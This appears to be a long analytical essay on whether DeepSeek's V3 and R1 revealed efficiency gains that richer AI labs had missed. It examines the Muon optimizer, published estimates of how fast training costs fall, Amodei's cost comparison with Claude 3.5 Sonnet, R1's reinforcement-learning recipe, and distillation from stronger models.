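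Meta may have had sensible reasons for choosing a dense model, which is simpler to train and less likely to fail partway through a run. Meta also lets outsiders download its models, and V3 needs more memory than Llama because it has more parameters in total. At $2 per GPU-hour, the dense design added about $56 million to Meta's bill. That could have paid for many engineers, but a company with Meta's budget might accept the expense for a more reliable run.

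Llama was also an easy model to beat. Qwen, also a dense model, has less than a fifth as many parameters but did better than Llama on all four mathematics tests. A commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an essay about falling training costs, says Llama 3.1 405B is widely believed to have used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms. V3 uses about half as many parameters per token as Qwen, but the true saving must be more than twofold because V3 is the better model.

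Evidence from a closed lab is similar. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* reports that Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, Sonnet cost about five times as much to train as V3. Amodei argues that the normal fall in costs explains the gap.

### Muon, an optimizer from speed contests

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Labs used one called AdamW by default for nearly a decade, and DeepSeek trained V3 with it. In 2024, Keller Jordan and several colleagues published an alternative, Muon, which had set speed records in public contests to train a small model to a fixed score. Entering such a contest costs very little, so any large lab could have afforded to search for a better optimizer.

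AdamW adjusts the step for each parameter separately. Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters W as one object:

M = μ × (previous M) + gradient

O = (M Mᵀ)^(−1/2) M

new W = W − η × O

The gradient shows how the error responds to each parameter. The matrix M is a running total of recent gradients, μ sets how quickly old ones fade, and η is the step size. M combines independent directions, each with its own strength, and a few usually dominate. The middle line keeps the directions but sets every strength to about one, so the model also learns along the weak ones.

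Calculating O exactly is slow, so Muon approximates it with repeated matrix multiplication. This has the same effect as putting each strength x through the following formula five times:

f(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A strength of 0.1 comes out at 0.71 and a strength of 0.01 at 0.70, so a tenfold difference almost disappears.

The method needed a change to scale up. When Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, tested it on larger models, some parameters grew so large with longer training that they threatened the model's numerical precision, and the gain over AdamW decreased (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*). Moonshot fixed this by shrinking every parameter slightly at each step, as AdamW already does.

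The size of Muon's steps also depended on the shape of the matrix. O has A rows and B columns, and all its strengths are one, so its squared entries add up to the smaller of A and B. Dividing by the A × B entries gives an average of 1 ÷ max(A, B), so large matrices move too little and small ones too much. Moonshot multiplied each update by √max(A, B) to cancel the effect.

Liu and colleagues found that, with these changes, Muon needed about 52% as many FLOP as AdamW for comparable performance, a compute multiplier of about 1.9x. They then used Muon to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

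Other measured gains are smaller. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens to reach the same error, though the advantage held or grew as the model read more text per step. Much of the later literature repeats Moonshot's 52% figure without retesting it. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), for instance, cites it for pretraining and calls the evidence for later stages of training mixed.

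Muon can also reduce the text needed for training without reducing the time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW on two small language models and two image models. Muon had the lower error in all 20 paired comparisons at equal data, but AdamW was ahead on the language models when compared by training time, because Muon's calculations took up more than half of that time. A poor choice of settings also hurt Muon more. With a setting drawn at random, Muon fell short by 13.66% on a measure of performance over the run, compared with 7.52% for AdamW.

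Muon's extra computing time matters much less in large runs. Nvidia timed the training of Kimi K2, a Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, on 256 of its newer chips. Switching from AdamW to Muon cut the speed of the model's own arithmetic from 1,051 to 1,029 trillion operations per second per chip, or about 2%. This is expected because Muon's work per step depends on the number of parameters, and a large run reads far more text per step. Even the smallest reported saving in text would outweigh a 2% slowdown. A reasonable range for Muon's multiplier in large-scale pretraining is therefore about 1.1x to 1.9x, though the top of the range rests largely on one lab's experiments.

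Moonshot tested Muon at a trillion parameters with Kimi K2, released in July 2025. Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025) report in *Kimi K2* that they pretrained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single sudden jump in error. This took another fix, because in a trial model with 53 billion parameters, the scores for matches between queries and keys soon passed 1,000, a level that usually makes training unstable. Moonshot therefore checked the highest score in each attention head after every step, and shrank that head's query and key parameters whenever the score exceeded 100. The report relies on the Moonlight experiments for evidence that Muon was more efficient, so it doesn't show how much computation Muon saved at a trillion parameters.

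Other developers have since adopted Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and DeepSeek's own V4 as models pretrained with it. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on another large mixture-of-experts model, names Muon as the main optimizer. Motif's developers found that Moonshot's fix could shrink a set of shared key parameters towards zero, so using Muon at scale still requires some care.

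Muon supports the missed-gains view better than Llama does. Labs had kept the same default optimizer for years, and people working on tiny models found one that seems better. But DeepSeek had missed it too. Moonshot scaled Muon up during the sixteen months between V3 and V4, which came out in April 2026. So a shortage of chips didn't lead DeepSeek to this gain. The multiplier is also below 2x, far from the tenfold gain that would trouble Christiano.

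Labs may also have had good reason to wait. Liu and colleagues cite nine other papers that try to improve on AdamW, and a lab that tried every new optimizer in its largest run would have ruined some of those runs. Muon's early failures at larger sizes are the kind of risk Epoch AI had in mind.

### A missed gain or a different choice

Three observations would be good evidence that a rival missed a useful method. The first is a controlled test in which the method saves computation at the rival's scale and on its hardware. The second is the rival adopting the method in its next model without any change in its chips or goals. The third is testimony from the rival's engineers that they hadn't known about the method or had wrongly dismissed it.

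A rival that used more GPU-hours did not necessarily miss a cheap gain. It may have spent more to finish sooner, to avoid a risky run, or to train a different kind of model. A method that helps only when links between GPUs are slow is also not evidence that labs with fast links missed anything. Even labs with H800s may not need every such method. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on H800s and closely followed V3's design, but left out V3's grouping of experts.

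By the same standard, DeepSeek missed small gains in V3. Moonshot tested different numbers of experts while keeping the computation per token fixed. A model with 48 times as many experts as it used for each token needed about 13% less computation to reach the same error than one with 32 times as many, which is V3's ratio. Moonshot also halved V3's 128 attention heads, because doubling the heads had reduced the error by only 0.5–1.2% but added 83% to the computation needed to run the model on very long texts. DeepSeek may have had reasons for both settings. Larger pools of experts, for example, make training harder to organise. Every lab's models probably still have room for gains of this size.

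The main objection to the view that richer labs missed these gains is that closed labs may have had equivalent methods all along. Thompson himself mentions the belief that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was a mixture of 16 experts with about 110 billion parameters each. If so, OpenAI was using a mixture of experts, the main source of V3's saving over Llama, almost two years before V3. An optimizer as good as Muon would be even easier to keep secret, since nothing about a finished model obviously reveals it.

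A lab that published nothing about a method may or may not have had it, so it is too convenient to excuse every apparent miss on the grounds of secrecy. The public evidence is strongest against labs that describe their models in detail, because their omissions are visible. The argument about steady progress may still hold, though, if only one or two frontier labs already had the savings. The best models would then reflect those savings, and Meta's omission would mostly have hurt Meta.

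## The case that DeepSeek was on the existing cost trend

Outsiders don't know which methods the closed labs had, but they can check whether V3's training cost was unusual for its date. Training costs were falling quickly before DeepSeek released anything. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls several-fold every year, a competent lab should be able to match a year-old model for a fraction of its original cost. Doing so wouldn't show that richer labs had missed a cheap gain.

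Much of the surprise in January 2025 came from comparing V3 with old models or with company budgets. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the American policy institute RAND, describes a GPT-4-level model for $5.6 million as challenging assumptions about what frontier AI requires. But GPT-4 was 21 months old when V3 came out, and if costs fall fourfold a year, they would have fallen about elevenfold in that time. Amodei made the trend argument in full in his January essay and compared V3 with a newer model, Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

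### Amodei's calculation

Amodei first says Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, not billions, so the gap to explain is between tens of millions of dollars and about six million. The billions in the headlines are what companies spend on chips and research as a whole, while DeepSeek's $5.576 million covers only V3's final training run.

He guesses that the cost of a given capability falls about 4x a year, so by the end of 2024 a model as good as Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-4o should have cost 3–4x less than those models did.

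Finally, he adjusts for quality. V3 was worse than those models by about 2x "on the scaling curve", meaning DeepSeek would have needed about twice the computation to match them. He thinks 2x is generous to DeepSeek, since Sonnet was still much better at real-world programming. Multiplying this twofold gap by the fourfold fall in cost gives 8x, so a cost one-eighth of Sonnet's would be normal.

on-trend cost of V3 = Sonnet's cost ÷ (yearly factor ^ years between them × quality gap)

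Amodei wouldn't give an exact cost for Sonnet, but "a few" tens of millions probably means $20–50 million.

| If Sonnet cost | V3 on trend would cost | V3's reported $5.576 million is |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2.5 million | 2.2x above trend |
| $30 million | $3.75 million | 1.5x above trend |
| $50 million | $6.25 million | 11% below trend |

V3 beats the trend only if Sonnet cost more than 8 × $5.576 million, or about $45 million. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was on trend at best and probably not even that, and on his figures this holds for most of the plausible range of Sonnet's cost.

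### Changing the inputs

The 8x figure assumes a full year of progress between the two models. Amodei says Sonnet was trained nine to twelve months before his essay and V3 in November and December 2024, and he describes V3 as close to US models that were seven to ten months older. At 4x a year, costs fall by 2.2–3.2x in seven to ten months, less than the 3–4x he uses. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, he spoke more loosely of models trained half a year to a year earlier. With a gap of seven to ten months, the break-even cost of Sonnet drops from $45 million to between $25 million and $35 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was almost exactly on trend.

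The quality gap is harder to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 179 models' results on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. In the Llama models used for calibration, doubling the training computation raised the score by about 0.12 on average, so Amodei's 2x gap between Sonnet and V3 is worth about 0.12. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and the October version 1.97, a larger difference than that gap. The choice of benchmarks may also shift scores by about as much as the gap, since scores were 0.12 higher on benchmarks that labs publicise than on ones they don't, though that difference could be chance.

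The next table shows, in millions of dollars, how much Sonnet must have cost for V3 to beat the trend. It uses both 8.5 months, the middle of Amodei's range, and the full year in his calculation.

| Yearly fall in cost | Equal quality, 8.5 months | V3 2x worse, 8.5 months | Equal quality, 12 months | V3 2x worse, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68x | 8 | 16 | 9 | 19 |
| 3x | 12 | 24 | 17 | 33 |
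| 4x | 15 | 30 | 22 | 45 |
| 6x | 20 | 40 | 33 | 67 |
| 16x | 40 | 79 | 89 | 178 |

If Sonnet cost between $20 million and $50 million, these inputs can make V3 look about six times cheaper than the trend or about nine times more expensive. Nobody outside Anthropic can settle whether DeepSeek was slightly ahead of the trend or slightly behind it. But even with the figures most favorable to DeepSeek, V3 falls short of the tenfold saving beyond the trend that would count as a large unclaimed gain.

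The choice of reference model can produce a result of the same size. V3's elevenfold saving over Llama 3.1 405B came only five months after Llama's release. At 4x a year, costs fall 1.8x in that time, so V3 was about six times below trend. Much of that gap exists because Meta had chosen an expensive design, which put Llama above the trend. Ho and colleagues give a more extreme example of comparing just two models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. If that rate continued for a year, it would be a 244-million-fold improvement.

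### How fast the trend is

Everything in the calculation scales with the yearly factor, and researchers disagree about it by more than tenfold.

| Source | What the estimate measures | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Computation to match a 2012 image-recognition program, 2012–2019 | 1.68x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining computation for a fixed error in predicting text, 2012–2023 | About 3x |
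| Amodei, January 2025 | A guess at the current rate | About 4x |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | Training computation for a fixed score across many benchmarks | About 6x (1–50x) |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, December 2025 | Least computation any known model has needed to reach a given score, 2023–2025 | 16–60x |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Best guess for all training, including reinforcement learning | About 10x (2–50x) |

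The 1.68x annual rate comes from a paper by Amodei's former team at OpenAI. The paper tracked only one task, matching the performance of the image-recognition program AlexNet. Its finding is probably the one Christiano had in mind in his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky. Amodei thought the rate had risen a lot since the paper.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used over 200 test results for language models on two standard collections of writing. It estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed score had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of five to fourteen. That is a fall of 2.8x a year, which most people round to 3x. The method falsely assumes that all labs have equally good software at any one time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate badly in either direction, and that the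 true rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower.

The 6x estimate comes from the combined benchmark scores, and its range shows how thin the data is. Ho and colleagues model a score C as

C = k × ln(training computation) + b

where k is how much extra computation helps and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three generations of Llama, because within one generation Meta changed the size of the model but kept the recipe the same. The average was 0.168. They then found that b rose by about 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The computation needed for a fixed score therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6x a year. But the k of the newest Llama models was only 0.12, and using those models alone gives 20x a year, compared with 4–5x from the older ones. Other methods applied to the same scores gave anything from 2.7x to 20x.

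Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects these figures and adds a newer estimate of 10x a year. Its author, Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 and 2025 papers, presents that number as a rough guess. One of his simpler checks compares gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with GPT-3, a 2020 model trained with about the same amount of computation. The newer model does much better on exam questions, and the improvement works out at 2–5x a year. Nothing published since has narrowed the range much. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needed the rate for a model of automated AI research and found that existing estimates still differ by a factor of ten.

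The estimates get larger down the table partly because the later ones include more kinds of improvement. The 2024 paper leaves out everything after pretraining, while Epoch AI's guess includes reinforcement learning. All of them include gains from better data. Ho points out that GPT-2 and V3 came out almost six years apart, and that 10x a year would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency between two designs that don't look very different. He thinks much of the gain came from better training text. If so, the methods in DeepSeek's papers may explain only part of why it was on the trend.

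Amodei's 4x is on the low side of the published estimates, and a higher one would have made V3 look worse.

### Why catching up is faster

The 16–60x figure measures a different quantity, catch-up progress, which is how fast the cost of an already achieved capability falls. It comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an essay by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The essay separates this from progress at the frontier, which is the increase in the best capability that better algorithms bring for a given amount of computation.

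The essay measures catch-up by finding the first model to reach a given score on a benchmark index, then each later model that reached the same score with less computation than any before it, and fitting a line through them. Repeating this for scores five points apart gives rates from 2x to about 30,000x a year. The median is 16x, and an average weighted by how much the author trusts each line is about 60x. His overall guess is 20x, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 200x.

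Catching up is faster for several reasons. The first lab to reach a capability often uses a huge amount of computation, which leaves the next lab plenty of waste to remove. Grok 3, for example, was the first model in the data to reach one of the scores, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less computation, by the essay's estimates. A follower also knows that the goal is reachable and may have read how others reached it. It can also train on text written by a stronger model, which can save a lot of computation.

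Some of the measured speed may not be real progress. Critics in the comments pointed out that newer models are more likely to have trained for the benchmarks in the index. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which improves their scores but requires more computation per use. One critic blamed the result on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3. When the author removed both, the average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The critic then withdrew the claim. The critic's own forecast for the following year, a fall of about 13x, was close to the author's 20x.

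V3 was catching up with Sonnet, so a catch-up rate seems the natural one to use. If Sonnet cost $30 million and costs fell 16x a year, then given the 2x quality gap and the 8.5 months between the models, V3 would have been on trend at about $2.1 million. It would then have cost two and a half times the on-trend amount.

But that comparison is partly circular. Three of the essay's lines start on 24 December 2024 or 20 January 2025, around the releases of V3 and R1, so DeepSeek's own models are probably the starting points. Those lines fall 17–26x a year, but they measure how quickly other developers undercut DeepSeek, so they can't show that a trend that fast existed before V3. Most closed models are also missing from the data, because outsiders don't know how much computation they took. And if a catch-up rate is high partly because followers train on the leaders' outputs, we can't tell from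 V3's place on that trend whether DeepSeek got there by ordinary progress or by copying.

The 3x estimate is a better guide to what people could have expected, because Ho and colleagues published it in March 2024, nine months before V3. Yudkowsky's complaint that one can always find a fitting trend line afterwards therefore doesn't apply to it. Allowing for the 2x quality gap, V3 would be on this trend if Sonnet cost between $24 million and $33 million to train. V3 is therefore unremarkable if Sonnet cost $30 million, and at most about twice as cheap as expected if Sonnet cost $50 million.

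### What an on-trend price leaves open

Amodei was a rival of DeepSeek and a defender of the export controls, so he had reasons to want V3 to look ordinary. He is also the only source for the two most important figures, Sonnet's cost and the 2x quality gap.

He also compares DeepSeek's saving with the fall in the price of using models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, did better on almost all benchmarks and cost users about a tenth as much, so the price fell by over 6x a year. But prices include profit and the cost of running the model, so they can fall much faster than the cost of training.

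Other people in the industry agreed with him. In early 2025, Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who writes a newsletter about the AI race, asked researchers at leading US labs about DeepSeek's results. One told him they were within the range expected from standard algorithmic improvement. Another said that "nothing about it is unexpected", but granted that DeepSeek's people were talented. These researchers didn't deal with customers, so they had less reason than a salesperson to play down a rival, but they were anonymous and worked for DeepSeek's competitors. They said a saving of this size was normal, but didn't say that their labs already had DeepSeek's methods.

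Amodei writes that both US and Chinese labs will soon apply DeepSeek's innovations, "to the extent that US labs haven't already discovered them", which leaves open whether US labs already had them. He says Anthropic took notice when V3 came out, and he singles out its handling of the key-value cache as particularly innovative. A model can be on trend and still contain ideas that other labs lacked, because the trend is the sum of such ideas from many labs.

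A cost trend can also include gains that labs were slow to adopt. In 2020 an OpenAI paper, co-written by Amodei, advised developers on how to divide extra computation between a larger model and more training text. It favoured larger models too heavily, partly because the team had drawn its conclusions from small ones. DeepMind corrected the advice in 2022, finding that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the correction saved about 3.7x at the scale of 2023 models, nearly as much as a year of Amodei's trend. Using it required no new invention. If the largest labs had followed the 2020 advice, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, they missed this gain for about two years, and the cost curve still looked steady afterwards. Gundlach and colleagues don't know, however, which recipe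 many developers used.

Their wider result makes the smooth trend less reassuring. They trained small models with older and newer methods and extrapolated the results to larger sizes. Together, the correction and the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer made up 88% of the efficiency gain they could account for, on a logarithmic scale. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, so the same idea kept producing new savings as budgets rose. The steady trend may therefore come mostly from two ideas and much larger budgets, rather than a steady flow of discoveries. The 88% is only a rough indication, because the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude.

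This weakens Amodei's argument as evidence that cheap gains are scarce, but it matters less for the rest of Christiano's view. If labs sometimes take two years to notice a 3.7x saving and costs still fall at a fairly even pace, progress is as gradual as Christiano expected, even though labs search for savings less thoroughly than he supposed.

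## The case that followers save by copying leaders

A lab that reaches a capability second can spend less than the first lab did without being better at research, because the first lab also paid for the approaches that failed. Suppose the first lab tries ten approaches at $5 million each and one works. A follower that knows which one worked can get the same method for $5 million instead of $50 million. The follower's lower spending wouldn't show that the leader had missed anything.

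OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, wrote in December 2024, the month of V3's release, that "it is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works". *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, an early 2025 essay from Second Thoughts, quotes him. It also quotes a speaker at a closed-door meeting of Chinese investors and researchers, who thought followers needed only a tenth as much computation as leaders.

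This saving mostly doesn't appear in the $5.6 million figure for V3, which excludes failed experiments. Copying can make a final run cheaper only if the follower adopts a more efficient recipe or trains on the leader's output.

### Three ways to keep up with a richer lab

*Keeping up with the GPTs*, an April 2026 essay by Epoch AI, distinguishes three ways a lab with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power can use that power more efficiently. It can invent better methods, replicate the leaders' methods, or train on text written by the leaders' models. Epoch AI examines whether each approach helps such a lab more than it helps the leaders. If both benefit equally, a tenfold gap in computing power stays tenfold. The gap can be even wider. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

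Only invention could take a poor lab past the leaders, but Epoch AI thinks rich labs are probably better at it.

Followers learn from gossip, published hints, and researchers who change jobs. Knowing that something is possible also helps. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners attempted seriously once someone had done it. Within seven months, a small academic team had partly replicated AlphaFold 2, Yudkowsky's example of a combination of techniques that only DeepMind knew how to make. The team's program scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and used perhaps half the computation.

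Epoch AI still doubts that replication can make up for a tenfold gap. Even a lab that immediately understands a new method must train a new model, which might take three months while the leaders move on. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying hasn't spared them the cost of finding out what works. Rich labs can also copy poor ones, especially those that publish their methods.

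Epoch AI is most optimistic about training on the leaders' output, though it doubts that this would close a tenfold gap either.

Epoch AI's division was meant to show who can compete, but it also helps in judging whether leaders missed cheap gains. A method that DeepSeek invented might be a gain that others had missed. If DeepSeek replicated a leader's method, that leader already had it. If DeepSeek saved money by training on a leader's output, the saving isn't evidence about methods.

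### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 is the clearest case of replication. In mid-September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning and didn't publish its training method. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, on 20 January 2025, with a paper on how it had trained the model. A peer-reviewed version by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, appeared in *Nature* that September.

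DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, starting from the pretrained version of V3. DeepSeek instructed the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, but gave it no examples of good reasoning. A program checked each answer, for instance by running code against test cases, and rewarded the model for correct answers and the right layout. Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model learned to write longer solutions and to go back and check its own steps.

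*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer online version of the paper, reports that the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in every training step. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to more than five million attempts. Accuracy jumped after about 8,200 steps, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens.

DeepSeek used its own algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The standard alternative, PPO, needs a second model that predicts how well an unfinished answer will turn out. That model is usually about as large as the one in training, and its job is especially hard when a long solution may contradict its own earlier steps. GRPO does without it by comparing several answers to the same question:

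A = (reward for this answer − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If only 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If 12 are correct, each correct one gets only about +0.6, so the model learns more from a right answer to a question it usually gets wrong. Training then changes the model to increase the following quantity, averaged over the group:

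min(ρ × A, clip(ρ) × A) − β × drift

Here ρ is how much likelier the answer has become since the model wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ within set limits, which discourages the model from changing too much in response to one batch of answers. Drift is how far the model has moved from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drift. PPO keeps three large models in memory, while GRPO needs only two, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

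GRPO seems to save resources rather than produce better models. When DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on a small model, PPO did much worse with its usual settings but nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) argues that the questions and rewards matter most and that labs can substitute one such algorithm for another.

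DeepSeek can't have copied GRPO from o1, because it published the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) seven months before OpenAI announced o1. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on a set of mathematics problems. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek also used GRPO for V2 and V3.

R1-Zero's writing was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 from the same pretrained model in four stages:

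1. It trained the model on a few thousand solutions that R1-Zero had written and that people and V3 had tidied up.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for sticking to one language.
3. It collected about 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly correct solutions from the stage-two model, added about 200,000 general examples, and trained on all of them.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

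The extra stages raised R1's score on the AIME mathematics test only slightly above R1-Zero's, to 79.8%, but they raised its score for following instructions from 46.6% to 83.3%.

R1 roughly matched o1's 79.2% on AIME and did slightly better on one set of programming problems. It was well behind on factual questions, scoring 30.1% to o1's 47.0%. Factual recall depends heavily on the pretrained model, and reinforcement learning on mathematics doesn't teach it, so OpenAI probably still had the better base model.

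### What DeepSeek took from o1

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher whom Second Thoughts quotes, thought OpenAI's proof that the approach worked "did most of the heavy lifting" for those who followed.

He thought some details had also leaked through conversations in San Francisco. He thought a follower who knew which dead ends to avoid could replicate o1 in a few months. His example of a dead end was tree search, in which a program systematically explores many partial solutions, as AlphaGo did with moves. He said he wasn't accusing anyone of spying.

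DeepSeek's own account only partly fits this argument. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company's researchers tried tree search but gave it up because there were too many possible continuations. They also tried and dropped a method that scores each step of a solution. So DeepSeek paid for at least some failed experiments itself. Hendrycks himself noted that its 2024 papers show it was already working on reasoning through reinforcement learning.

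DeepSeek also tested whether the method works on a model that can't have been trained on o1's output. It took a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, the month before o1, and trained it with about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. This supports the idea that the method works without o1's output, but the scores are far below R1-Zero's.

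Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, but this tenfold gap is weak evidence that replication saves compute. The o1 figure is a speculative guess that assumes OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the later training added little. V3's pretraining accounts for most of R1's total, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. The gap is therefore mainly between two pretrained models, V3 and GPT-4o, and we can infer little from it about the compute needed to copy o1's reasoning.

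DeepSeek puts the cost of R1's additional training at only $294,000, about a twentieth of V3's reported cost. Amodei attributed this to reasoning models being at an early stage, when labs still used little reinforcement learning, so several companies with a strong pretrained model could briefly match one another. He expected this to end as labs scaled up.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero still showed publicly how simple the training of a reasoning model could be. OpenAI had already shown that such models worked, but researchers outside the leading labs had no clear founding paper and had to guess from blog posts. Interconnects describes R1-Zero as the first open model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning without first training it to imitate examples.

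Closed labs may have known this already, though the evidence is hearsay. Hendrycks assumed that almost every leading lab had an internal model as good as o1, and Epoch AI heard that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

Second Thoughts asks why nobody had used the method sooner if it was so easy. Google, Meta and Anthropic had the money and the motive, and the basic idea wasn't new. The method looks like a better candidate for a missed gain than anything in V3, since a small amount of extra training raised a model's AIME score about fivefold.

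But a method that is cheap to adopt can still have been expensive to find. Second Thoughts guesses that OpenAI, which had worked on reasoning for years, spent hundreds of millions of dollars on o1, while DeepSeek spent perhaps $10 million or less on R1 after V3. The method may also have needed better pretrained models than labs had earlier. In DeepSeek's first tests, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters didn't improve much on AIME, and the gains appeared only in models with 32 billion or more. The specialised mathematics model seems to have been an exception. If rivals couldn't have found the method cheaply before September 2024, they hadn't overlooked an easy gain.

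### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. In the original version, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Someone who can only read a rival's answers has less information but can still train a model on the text, and people now call this distillation too.

DeepSeek gave a clear demonstration of copying when it trained several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek used R1's probabilities, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes training on written examples, which an outsider could have done. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, equal to 0.03% of the text used to pretrain V3.

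The table combines Epoch AI's summary of the results with two comparisons from DeepSeek's paper. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Parameters each token uses | AIME 2024 | Mathematics problems (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
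| Qwen, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | Not published | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

A 32-billion-parameter model trained by distillation beat one of the same size trained by reinforcement learning on every test, even though the latter had gone through more than 10,000 training steps. The distilled model benefits from trial and error that the developer of its teacher model has already paid for.

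The benefit of distillation varies by subject. The smallest student beat GPT-4o at mathematics but did far worse at science. Epoch AI calculates that distillation cut the pretraining needed for a given mathematics score by several orders of magnitude, but only several-fold for science. It therefore looked for evidence on broader abilities. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, did better than the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Epoch AI treats that sixfold saving as an upper limit on distillation's benefit because other improvements also contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

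From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut computation several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Student models lose ability as they get smaller, and may do well mainly on the tests they were trained for. Leaders can also keep their best models private, and a follower probably still has to run its own reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well on many kinds of task.

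Distillation could explain V3's large lead over Llama 3.1 in mathematics and programming, but so could the extra mathematics and code in V3's training text.

### The accusations and DeepSeek's answer

In January 2025, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' output, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of a Nature news article. Second Thoughts mentions a report that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained such output without permission, and a rumour that DeepSeek had got hold of o1's hidden reasoning. It says that nobody had substantiated any of this. Because OpenAI hid that reasoning, DeepSeek could have collected o1's answers through ordinary use, but not the reasoning behind them.

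During peer review of the Nature paper, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that V3's pretraining text came only from web pages and e-books and ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1. DeepSeek admits that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It says it didn't include those answers on purpose.

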